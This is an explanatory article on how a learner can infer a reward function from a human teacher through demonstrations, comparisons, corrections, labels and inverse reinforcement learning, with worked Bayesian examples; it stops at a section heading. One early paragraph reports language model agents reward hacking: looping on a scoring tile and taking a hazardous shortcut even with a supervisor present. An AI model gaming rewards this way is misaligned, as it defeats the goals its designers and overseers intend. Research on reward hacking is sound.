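# Query Types for Learning a Reward Function from a Human Teacher

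## Learning a reward function by asking a teacher

A reward function scores a machine's behaviour, with higher scores for behaviour closer to what somebody wants. It is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get the most reward. Usually a programmer writes the reward function by hand. In reward learning, a program or robot (the learner) instead starts out unsure of the reward function and infers it from a person (the teacher), who can recognise good behaviour but may have no formula for it.

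The learner can ask the teacher to demonstrate the task, pick the better of two attempts, grade a single attempt, correct an attempt, or say which properties of the task matter. Each of these is a query type, and researchers disagree about which types a learner should rely on.

### Why not write the reward by hand

Experts often get hand-written rewards wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 reinforcement learning practitioners a toy problem. A creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should stay fed for as many time steps as possible, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best strategy was not the one they intended.

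The four numbers can reward the wrong behavior. If being hungry but not thirsty gets as much reward as being fed, the creature does best by walking to the water and drinking forever. Booth and colleagues attributed part of the problem to experts misunderstanding what the numbers meant. The experts rated how good each situation was compared with the others, but the algorithm adds the numbers up over the whole run. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error.

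A program that optimises a faulty reward tends to exploit the fault, which is called reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into small text-based grid worlds and recorded both the reward visible to the model and a hidden score for the real goal. In a boat race that rewarded driving over arrow tiles, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single tile and never went round the course. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps and collected more visible reward (24 points against 9), so the looping is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it would be if it had earned the higher reward. A clearer example is the world in which the short way to the goal leads through a hazard. All four models took it whether or not a supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points of visible reward but only 13 of the hidden score.

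Writing a reward function by hand is harder outside toy worlds. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what a suitable reward function would be for a household robot or for a car in a busy city. Learning the reward from people avoids having to write it, but human answers are expensive and a learned reward can also be wrong. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* analyses the second problem mathematically. A learned reward can fit its data closely and still produce bad behaviour, because optimising it can lead a program into situations that the data did not cover. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes a middle way, in which a person first writes a rough reward and the learner then repairs it using the person's preferences.

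### States, trajectories and features

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands and how far the cup in its gripper tilts. In each state the robot takes an action, which leads to the next state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The teacher's preferences are about trajectories, so the reward function here takes a trajectory and returns a number.

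There are too many possible trajectories to score each one separately, so the usual approach is to describe a trajectory by a few features, measurable properties such as its duration or the number of rug squares it touches. Finding good features takes work. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start from everyday instructions for a driver, such as "avoid traffic", and keep asking why each one matters until they reach a basic aim, in this case saving time. They then look for a way to measure that aim, such as the length of the trip in seconds.

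A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is the trajectory, the $\phi$'s are its features and the $w$'s are the weights. Suppose reaching the door is worth 5 and each rug square is worth −1. A route that crosses three rug squares to the door scores 2, a route that reaches the door without touching the rug scores 5, and standing still scores 0. If the learner already has the features, it only has to learn the weights. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) set up their problem this way in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, and most robotics work on query types does the same.

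The linear form keeps the computation manageable and lets people interpret the learned reward by reading its weights. But because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the features themselves must capture any nonlinear relationship. If they don't, the learner can't represent the true reward, however well its questions are chosen. In simulations reported in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a linear reward model stopped improving while it still got more than 10% of preferences wrong, whereas a more flexible model given the same kind of questions kept improving.

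### Four routes past a rug

A small invented example lets us compare query types numerically. A robot stands at one end of a room, with the door at the other end and a rug in between. The robot has four options, and the learner considers three reward functions that the teacher might have. The scores below are rewards that have already been computed, so the example leaves out the features and weights behind them.

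| Route | What the robot does | "Speed" | "Off the rug" | "Compromise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crosses the rug | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Goes round the rug | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | Follows the edge of the rug | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| D | Stays put | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A teacher with the "Speed" reward wants the robot to reach the door quickly. A teacher with the "Off the rug" reward cares most about keeping the robot off the rug, and would rather it stayed put than touched the edge. A teacher with the "Compromise" reward likes the edge route best and the long way round second best. Each reward has a different best route, and staying put isn't the best option under any of them. The learner starts with no reason to favour any of the three rewards, so it gives each a probability of 1/3.

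Those three probabilities are the learner's belief. The belief before an answer is the prior and the belief after it is the posterior.

### A model of how people choose

To get from one to the other, the learner needs to know how likely each answer would be if a given reward were the true one. If teachers never made mistakes, they would always pick the option with the highest reward. Real teachers slip, get distracted, or can't see much difference. The standard way to allow for this is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which better options are more likely and the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that the teacher picks option $c$ from a set of options $C$ as

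$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward of the trajectory that the option stands for. They show that many sorts of human input fit this one formula, including a shove or a press of the off switch, provided that the learner can work out which trajectory each option stands for.

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. At β = 0, the teacher is equally likely to pick any option, so the answer carries no information. In the limit as β goes to infinity, the teacher always picks an option with the highest reward, so each answer becomes a hard constraint that rules out any reward function ranking another option above the chosen one.

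In the route example β is ln 2, about 0.69, which turns $e^{\beta r}$ into $2^r$, so each extra point of reward doubles an option's chances relative to the others. Suppose a teacher with the "Speed" reward can pick any of the four routes. The values of $2^r$ are 8 for A, 4 for C, and 2 each for B and D, which add up to 16. The teacher therefore picks A half the time, C a quarter of the time, and B and D an eighth of the time each. Doubling β would raise A's share to 73%.

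β means little apart from the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward changes the choice probabilities in exactly the same way as doubling β. This is why Bıyık and colleagues cap the size of the weights. It also means that values of β from different papers are hard to compare. In 2022 Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE*, set β to 20 for every query type, while much other work leaves it at 1, and that alone does not make their teachers more reliable.

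Jeon and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that a person's choices earn, on average, a reward within some margin of the best, and are otherwise as random as possible. A wider margin gives a smaller β. The formula leaves out people's systematic errors, but nearly all the work on query types starts from it.

### One update by hand

In an invented example, a robot can carry a full cup fast or slowly, and there are two candidate rewards. "Hurry" gives fast a score of 3 and slow a score of 1, while "Steady" gives fast 1 and slow 2. The learner starts with a 50% probability on each candidate, uses the same β of ln 2, and asks the teacher to choose between fast and slow. The teacher picks slow.

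If "Hurry" is true, the powers of two are 8 for fast and 2 for slow, so the chance of this answer was 2/10. If "Steady" is true, they are 2 and 4, and the chance was 4/6. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the prior:

- "Hurry": 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.100
- "Steady": 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.333

The two products add up to 0.433, and dividing each by that total gives a posterior of 23% for "Hurry" and 77% for "Steady". If the teacher independently gives the same answer again, the 77% becomes the new prior and "Steady" rises to 92%.

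The assumed β strongly affects how much the learner concludes from each answer. If the learner had doubled β, one answer would have raised the probability of "Steady" to 93%, as two answers did before. With an infinite β, one answer would have ruled out "Hurry" permanently, and if that answer was a mistake, no later answer could have restored the true reward. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in simulation that setting β too high did substantial harm when the teacher was noisy, while setting it too low did much less. They also argue that β should differ between query types, since picking one of two videos may be much easier than steering a robot arm.

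### Waiting for data or asking for it

Bayes' rule works the same way wherever the answer comes from. A passive learner uses the data it is given, typically a batch of demonstrations that people recorded beforehand, while an active learner chooses its next query based on its remaining uncertainty about the reward function.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe how passive data can leave a person's preferences ambiguous. For example, someone shows a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes doesn't. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may care a lot but have had too much else to watch. The demonstrations look the same either way, and more of the same kind won't show which is true, but a question about the laptop might.

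Merker and colleagues built a learner that looks for features that vary unusually across demonstrations and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. In simulation, it generally recovered the true reward faster than a learner that picked features at random. The evidence from people is weaker. In a study with 12 participants, the learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature it was unsure about, and only by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that improvement came from how the learner weighted the new demonstrations, which it used mainly as evidence about the named feature. When they applied the same weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

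An active learner commonly ranks its possible questions by expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty on average. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The three equally likely rewards in the route example amount to about 1.58 bits. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses expected information gain to pick which two trajectories to show next.

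The measure is only as good as its model of the teacher. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split the range in half, but no passenger could tell the two speeds apart. Under the Boltzmann model, the answer is nearly a coin flip when two options have nearly equal rewards, so a learner that takes the model into account would give the question almost no value.

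### Which question to ask

There are five main views on what the learner should ask for. The first favours demonstrations, since a single one can convey a lot about the whole task. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues point out in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025) that the teacher must then be able to perform the task. The second favours comparisons, which require only that the teacher can tell better from worse. The third favours labels, where a yes, a no or a score for one attempt is enough. The fourth is that the learner should ask about features directly, or let the teacher correct what it does, so that the answer addresses the specific part it has got wrong. The fifth is that the learner should choose the type of question itself. The system of Fitzgerald and colleagues, for example, estimates before every question whether a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a yes-or-no label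 would teach it the most, and can take into account how much effort each would require from the teacher.

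## How a query type is defined: what may be asked, what may be answered, what follows

To compare a demonstration with a yes-or-no label, we need a description that fits both. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Cui, Koppol et al., 2021) proposes describing every query type by the questions the learner can ask, the answers the teacher can give, and what each answer implies about the reward function.

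### Questions, answers and implications

The query space Q(s) is the set of questions of one type that the learner can ask from state s. The choice space C(q) is the set of answers the teacher can give to a question q. The choice implication is what the learner concludes about the reward function from the answer.

Cui and colleagues use the example of a robot that restocks warehouse shelves. Suppose the robot performs a movement and asks for a thumbs up or thumbs down. The query space contains every movement the robot could perform, and the choice space contains two answers. If the teacher may instead step in partway and change the movement, the query space stays the same, but the choice space becomes much larger because the teacher decides when to step in and what the robot should do from there.

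Cui and colleagues measure the implication of an answer by how uncertain the learner remains after hearing it. Fitzgerald and colleagues define it more concretely for their INQUIRE system, where every answer sorts trajectories into an accepted set, c⁺, and a rejected set, c⁻. Here are their definitions applied to the four routes past the rug.

| Query type | Q(s): what the learner may ask | C(q): what the teacher may answer | Example | Accepted | Rejected |
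|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One question: "Show me a route" | A, B, C or D | Teacher shows B | B | A, C, D |
| Comparison | Six questions, one for each pair of routes | Either route in the pair | Asked about A and B, teacher picks B | B | A |
| Correction | Four questions, one for each route the robot could show | Any route | Robot shows A, teacher changes it to B | B | A |
| Binary label | Four questions, one for each route the robot could show | Yes or no | Robot shows B, teacher says yes | B | A, C, D |
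| | | | Robot shows A, teacher says no | B, C, D | A |

The six comparisons follow from a rule in Cui and colleagues' paper. A robot that has k feasible trajectories and shows n of them at a time can ask "k choose n" possible questions. If it had ten routes and asked the teacher to rank three at a time, it would have 120 possible questions.

A demonstration query has one possible question and many possible answers, while a label query has many questions and two answers. In a demonstration the teacher can show any route, including the best one, but in a comparison the teacher can choose the best route only if the learner has included it. Suppose a teacher with the "Compromise" reward has to choose between A and D. Both score 1, so the choice is arbitrary, and the teacher has no way to indicate the edge route, C. Some researchers let the teacher answer "about equal", which removes the forced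 choice but still doesn't let the teacher indicate C.

### From accepted routes to a new belief

Fitzgerald and colleagues turn the two sets into a probability by adding up exponentiated rewards:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\sum_{\xi \in c^+} e^{\beta r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi \in c^+ \cup\, c^-} e^{\beta r(\xi)}}$$

The numerator includes the accepted trajectories, and the denominator includes both the accepted and rejected ones. When there is only one accepted trajectory, this is the Boltzmann-rational formula with the accepted and rejected trajectories as the options.

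With β again set to ln 2, a demonstration of B has probability 2/16 under "Speed", 8/16 under "Off the rug" and 4/16 under "Compromise". With a prior of 1/3 on each reward, Bayes' rule gives the first row below. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Answer | "Speed" | "Off the rug" | "Compromise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of B | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| B picked over A | 12% | 48% | 40% |
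| A corrected to B | 12% | 48% | 40% |
| "Yes" to B | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| "No" to A | 22% | 39% | 39% |

B is the accepted route in each of the first four rows, which differ only because the rejected routes differ. A teacher who demonstrates B has rejected C, the best route under "Compromise", which makes that reward less likely, whereas picking B over A reveals nothing about C.

The table also shows that a "yes" to B changes the belief exactly as much as a demonstration of B. This is a strong reading of "yes", because the definition treats all the other routes as rejected, even though someone who approves of one route may well approve of two others or prefer one of them.

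The simulated teacher in the INQUIRE experiments said "yes" more readily than this. Callaghan (2023) reports in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* that the teacher drew a random sample of trajectories and said "yes" to any trajectory that scored at or above the 75th percentile of that sample. A "yes" therefore meant that the trajectory was in roughly the top quarter, but the learner interpreted it as a choice of that trajectory over the others.

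### Where the robot stands when it asks

The table has a single demonstration question because Fitzgerald and colleagues assume the robot asks from whatever state it is in, so the only demonstration it can request is "show me what to do from here." In *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023), the learner chooses the starting state. A demonstration query then consists of a state, so there are as many questions as states. If the robot could start from any of 20 floor squares, it would have 20 demonstrations to choose from.

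This matters most after the first demonstration. A teacher who has already shown the best route from one end of the room will probably show much the same route again. Starting from a different square might make the detour round the rug longer, and the teacher's choice there could reveal how long a detour they would accept to keep the rug clean. Starting beyond the rug would not help tell the three kinds of teacher apart, since all of them would go straight to the door.

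Ijju's larger aim is to describe the whole questioning process as a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent whose actions change its state and earn rewards. The state is the learner's data and current reward function, and each action is a query. The teacher's answer is an observation, which the learner uses to update its data, its reward function or both. A separate reward measures how useful the query was.

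Query types also differ in how they change the stored trajectories. A label adds the trajectory the teacher judged, and a demonstration adds one the teacher made. A correction replaces an old trajectory with a new one. A comparison changes the reward function but leaves the stored trajectories unchanged.

Ijju also includes questions about features, which have no row in INQUIRE's table. The learner asks how useful one feature is and gives it more or less weight according to the answer. An answer such as "the rug matters" doesn't accept or reject any route, so it can't be expressed as accepted and rejected sets without some further step.

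Ijju reports no experiments, and rewriting a method as a decision process doesn't improve it. It does draw attention to how a question affects later ones, which the other definitions leave out. INQUIRE picks the question expected to give the most information immediately. In a decision process, the learner could ask a less informative question because it sets up a better one. Ijju suggests training a reinforcement learning program to choose queries this way.

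### An answer as a choice between trajectories

Jeon and colleagues explain how a learner can interpret a statement about the rug. They treat any human input as a reward-rational choice, meaning one that approximately maximises reward. To interpret an input, the learner needs to know which options the person was choosing from and which trajectories each option stands for.

The set of options can be explicit, as in a comparison, where the learner displays two trajectories and the teacher picks one. It can also be implicit, as in a demonstration, where the learner assumes that the teacher chose from all the trajectories they could have shown. An implicit set lets the teacher search through far more options than a robot could display.

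The grounding function, written ψ, connects options to trajectories. It is needed because the reward function scores trajectories and can't score a sentence or a shove. For comparisons and demonstrations the grounding is trivial, since each option already is a trajectory. Other inputs may fit several trajectories, and the learner then uses their average reward:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

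The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the trajectories that ψ assigns to an option. Three of the less obvious cases work as follows:

- **Language:** an instruction stands for all the trajectories that comply with it, each equally likely.
- **Proxy reward:** a hand-written reward function stands for the behaviour it produces in the environments where its designer tried it out.
- **Off switch:** pressing it stands for the robot's trajectory up to that moment followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the trajectory the robot was going to follow.

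Suppose the teacher can give one of two instructions, "keep off the rug" or "reach the door". Routes B and D comply with the first, and routes A, B and C comply with the second. Under the "Off the rug" reward, the complying routes have average scores of 2.5 and 1.67 respectively, so the teacher chooses "keep off the rug" with a probability of 64%. The probability is 33% under "Speed" and 41% under "Compromise". A learner that hears "keep off the rug" therefore raises its probability for the "Off the rug" reward from 33% to 46%. It would learn more from a demonstration of B, partly because staying put also complies with the instruction.

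The calculation depends on what else the teacher could have said. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moves complies, but a person who wanted it to stand still would presumably have said so. Including "stay still" among the teacher's options lets the learner take that into account.

The off switch is simpler. If the robot is about to take route A and the teacher switches it off before it moves, the learner treats this as a choice of D over A. "Off the rug" rises to 49% and "Speed" falls to 15%. The same calculation applies to an interruption as to an answer, even though nobody asked the teacher anything, so reward-rational choice covers more than queries.

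A physical correction needs the most elaborate grounding. When someone pushes a robot arm, the push changes the arm's position at only one moment. Jeon and colleagues ground the push in a whole trajectory by finding the smooth path that passes through the new position, keeps the same start and end, and stays as close as possible to the original. The options are all the pushes the person could have given. They also describe a variant called improvement, in which the person supplies a better trajectory and the learner compares it only with the robot's original. INQUIRE uses "correction" to mean an improvement in this sense.

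### When every answer is a constraint

At infinite β, the learner keeps only those reward functions for which

$$r(\psi(c^*)) \geq r(\psi(c)) \quad \text{for every option } c \text{ in } C$$

where $c^*$ is the teacher's choice. For simplicity, this version assumes that each option stands for a single trajectory.

With the four routes, a demonstration of B now leaves only "Off the rug", because A scores higher under "Speed" and C scores higher under "Compromise". Picking B over A rules out only "Speed". A demonstration of D rules out all three rewards, because D isn't the best route under any of them. With β at ln 2, the same demonstration would have given "Off the rug" a probability of 50% and the other two rewards 25% each.

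For a linear reward, the inequality from one comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half, and a demonstration makes many such cuts at once. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world with a rug and a goal. Comparing two routes that both end at the goal can't show whether the teacher cares about reaching it, but a demonstration can, because the teacher also passed over routes that don't end there.

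Constraints can also combine different kinds of input. In one example, a robot arm has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table, with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A designer first writes a proxy reward that works in two training environments. Many candidates fit that behaviour, but some produce bad trajectories in two new environments. The designer then improves one trajectory and answers one comparison. Because the answers are all correct, every remaining candidate produces the right trajectory in all four environments.

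### How much the teacher has to look at and do

Counting questions and answers by whole trajectories hides how much work a teacher does within each one. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), count the robot's and the teacher's individual actions instead. They use four measures:

- **Query size:** how many actions the learner presents to the teacher.
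- **Response size:** how many actions the teacher gives in reply.
- **Intervention options:** how many ways the teacher has of choosing which parts of the trajectory to respond to.
- **Response choice space:** how many different responses are possible.

The table below works these out for trajectories of ten steps, with four possible actions at each step.

| Archetype | Query type | Query size | Response size | Intervention options | Possible responses |
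|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Demonstration | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| Categorizing | Thumbs up or down | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sorting | Comparison of two | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sorting | Ranking of five | 50 | 5 | 0 | 120 |
| Evaluating | Correction | 10 | 0 to 10 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 4ⁱ if the teacher changes i steps |
| Evaluating | Critique | 10 | 0 to 10 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |

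The first column lists the four archetypes into which Koppol and colleagues sort the query types. In Showing, the teacher guides the restocking robot through putting an object on a shelf. In Categorizing, the teacher rates a placement the robot has made, and in Sorting, the teacher ranks several candidate places. In Evaluating, the teacher responds to part of what the robot does, for instance by adjusting its grip when an object looks likely to fall.

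The name "Evaluating" is misleading because it excludes ratings. Koppol and colleagues put ratings, such as three stars out of five for a robot's performance, under Categorizing. They reserve Evaluating for corrections and for critiques, in which the teacher marks the good or bad parts of a trajectory. The two archetypes differ in whether the teacher responds to the whole trajectory or chooses parts of it. Koppol and colleagues report that people found Evaluating the most demanding archetype, but this is not evidence against star ratings.

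Some of the counting is debatable. Koppol and colleagues give a comparison a response size of 2 because they treat it as a complete ordering of two items, although the teacher makes only one choice. They also treat the off switch as a special kind of critique that divides a trajectory into an acceptable first part and an unacceptable rest. In Jeon and colleagues' version, the person only chooses whether to press the switch, so the learner ignores that the person could have pressed it earlier.

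The numbers also don't measure difficulty directly. Koppol and colleagues expected mental load to rise with the size of a response and the number of possible responses. A demonstration has about a million possible responses in the table, but their participants found Showing one of the least demanding archetypes. People giving a demonstration just do the task, without going through a list of a million routes.

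### What the learner has to assume

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that implicit choice sets are risky, because the learner never observes them and may get them wrong. Their treatment of praise and punishment is an example. Studies have found that people reward a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues ground a reward in the trajectory the robot took and a punishment in the trajectory the person expected.

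Suppose the robot takes route B and the teacher approves. If the teacher expected A, the approval amounts to choosing B over A, and "Compromise" stays at 40%. If the teacher expected C, "Compromise" falls to 23%. Under INQUIRE's definition, in which a "yes" rejects every other route, it falls to 29%. The teacher's answer is the same in all three cases, and the learner cannot directly find out what the teacher expected.

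The teacher's options may also include other types of feedback. When a teacher can either correct a robot or switch it off, pressing the switch also means deciding not to correct it. Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world with a goal and lava. In one layout, every available correction led through the lava, so a sensible teacher would press the switch. A learner that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad and chose better routes in new environments. But when the simulated teacher picked between the two kinds of feedback at random, a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate did worse. This problem is smaller when the learner asks a specific question and the teacher can only answer it.

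Even a correctly identified choice set may be too large to use. The formula for a demonstration adds up the rewards of every trajectory the teacher could have shown, and in most tasks there are far too many. Fitzgerald and colleagues instead use a sample of trajectories made of random actions. Random actions rarely produce sensible behaviour, so the demonstration may score higher than every sampled trajectory under many different reward functions, and then it does little to show which of them is right. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections* (2024) objects that existing methods for learning from several kinds of feedback need either advance information about the person's possible tasks or a round of reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory, and a robot can't easily stop for that while someone is guiding its arm.

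INQUIRE's formula for corrections does not give valid probabilities for the teacher's replies. The choice space contains every trajectory, but the formula compares the teacher's new trajectory only with the one the robot showed. If the robot shows A, the formula gives each of the four possible replies (including leaving A as it is) a number between 0 and 1. These numbers add up to 1.23 under "Speed" and 2.47 under each of the other two rewards, but the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1. The main text of the INQUIRE paper mentions a normalising factor only for binary labels.

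After the teacher corrects A to B, the learner gives "Speed" a probability of 12% without rescaling the numbers, and 21% if they are rescaled to add up to 1. The full Boltzmann formula, with all four routes as options, gives 14%.

There is still a good reason to compare only two trajectories. According to Callaghan, the simulated teacher considered only trajectories at least as good as the one it saw, then picked the one with the best ratio of improvement to distance from the original. Such a teacher might change A to C because the edge of the rug is close by, even though it prefers B. The learner would then be right to conclude that C is at least as good as A, but wrong to conclude that C is the teacher's favourite of the four routes.

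The two-way comparison is therefore a cautious way to interpret a correction, but the learner gets no information from it when the teacher leaves a route alone. Suppose the robot shows C and the teacher changes nothing. The formula then compares C with itself, which gives the same result under every reward, so the learner's belief in each reward stays at 33%. If all four routes had been options, leaving C alone would have raised the learner's belief in "Compromise" to 57%.

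The comparison is also a poor guide to whether a correction is worth requesting. To calculate expected information gain, the learner needs the probability of each possible reply before asking. Without rescaling, the correction formula would give an estimate that isn't a true average over replies, so the learner couldn't fairly compare it with the estimates for demonstrations, comparisons and labels.

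## The case for asking for demonstrations

A demonstration query leaves the search for good behaviour to the teacher. Suppose the robot's planning software has never produced route C, along the edge of the rug, so the robot can only ask for comparisons among A, B and D. A teacher with the "Compromise" reward who is free to show any route shows C half the time. If the teacher shows C, the learner scores it alongside the other routes, and its probability for "Compromise" rises from 33% to 57%.

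A demonstration is also evidence about every route the teacher didn't choose. The teacher demonstrates A with probability 8/16 under "Speed" and 2/16 under each of the other two rewards. The priors are equal, so after a demonstration of A the posterior probabilities are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 2, or about 67% for "Speed" and 17% for each of the others. If the learner had only asked whether A was better than B, the answer "A" would have left "Speed" at 60% and "Compromise" at 25%.

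If the teacher never makes mistakes, one demonstration of A gives as much information as three comparisons (A over B, A over C and A over D), and in a room with a thousand routes it would give as much as 999. A demonstration is worth fewer comparisons if the teacher sometimes makes mistakes. Three separate comparisons won by A would raise the probability of "Speed" to 86%, because three mistakes are less likely than one. But no teacher will answer 999 comparisons, so the demonstration still has the advantage when there are many routes.

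### From behaviour back to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell assumed that the expert behaves optimally and worked out which reward functions would make that behaviour optimal.

In their version each state has its own reward, R(s), and the expert tries to collect as much as possible over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. Call the expert's action in each state $a_1$. The value V of a state is the total discounted reward that the expert collects from there on, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, where $P_{a_1}$ lists the probabilities of moving from each state to every other when the expert takes that action. Solving for V gives $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The expert is behaving optimally if and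 only if no other action $a$ would lead to states with a higher average value:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \geq 0$$

Suppose a world has two states, floor and rug, and one action leads to the floor and the other to the rug. If the expert always goes to the floor, the condition reduces to R(floor) ≥ R(rug). Many reward functions satisfy this, including one that gives zero to both states.

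Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the rewards that fit. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, they looked for a reward that makes the expert's action beat the next best one by a wide margin, and they capped the size of the rewards so that the margin couldn't grow forever. They also favoured rewards that are zero in most states. Finding the best reward under these criteria is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. But neither criterion comes from the teacher, and some ambiguity would remain after any number of demonstrations.

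Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), keep all the candidate rewards and give each a probability. They also let the expert make mistakes. In state $s$, the expert takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

where $Q^*$ is the total reward for taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, and α does the job of β. Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed steps gives the likelihood of the demonstration, and Bayes' rule does the rest. Ng and Russell's method turns out to be a special case. It returns the single most probable reward when the expert is optimal, the learner knows the expert's whole policy (what the expert would do in every state), and the prior favours rewards near zero.

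There are too many possible rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them with a random walk. At each step, their program proposes a slightly different reward and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of its probability to that of the current one. Because only this ratio matters, the program never has to calculate the total probability of the data. It still has to compute the best behaviour under each reward it tries, which takes a lot of computation. A later experiment in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) needed about 12,000 samples on a grid with 100 states, and each sample required solving a planning problem.

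The robot must eventually act on its posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is best for the average reward has the smallest expected loss. In the room, B and C both start with an average of 2. After the demonstration of A, the averages are 2.33 for A, 2 for C, 1.5 for B and 1.17 for D, so the robot takes A, though the edge route's average is close.

### Adding up every route

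Scoring one action at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) gives the example of a driver with three routes that earn the same reward, two of which share a road before they split. The driver is equally likely to take either road at the start, so the route that has a road to itself gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each.

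Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole routes instead. They take the average features of the demonstrated routes, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and look for a probability distribution over routes that has the same averages. Many distributions do. They choose the one with the highest entropy, which means that it is as spread out as it can be while still matching the averages. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

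$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{w \cdot \phi(\xi')}$$

where $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$ is the linear reward of the trajectory. This is Boltzmann-rational choice among all possible routes, with β set to 1. To learn the weights, the program compares the demonstrated features with those that its current weights predict. If the drivers use more motorway than predicted, it raises the weight on motorways, and it carries on until the two match.

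The hard part is Z, the sum over every route. A robot that makes 20 moves with four choices each time has about 1.1 trillion routes, and the sum changes whenever the weights do. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the routes by working backwards from the end:

$$Z_t(s) = \sum_a e^{R(s)} Z_{t-1}(s_a), \qquad Z_0(s) = 1$$

Here $Z_t(s)$ covers all the ways of continuing from state $s$ with $t$ moves left, and $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Routes that meet in the same state share the rest of the calculation, so on a grid of 100 squares, accounting for the trillion routes takes only 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 small steps.

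This works if the program can list the states, which is often impossible for a physical robot. An arm with seven joints and only ten positions per joint has ten million configurations. Researchers then use approximations. Jeon and colleagues mention several, including a quadratic approximation around the demonstrated trajectory and importance sampling, which estimates the sum from a weighted sample of trajectories.

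Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The program learned what the drivers cared about from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403. On average, its predictions matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. So the learned reward captured something beyond speed, but not much. Even in this test, they saved time by comparing each trip with only a limited class of reasonably good routes.

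### Choosing where the teacher starts

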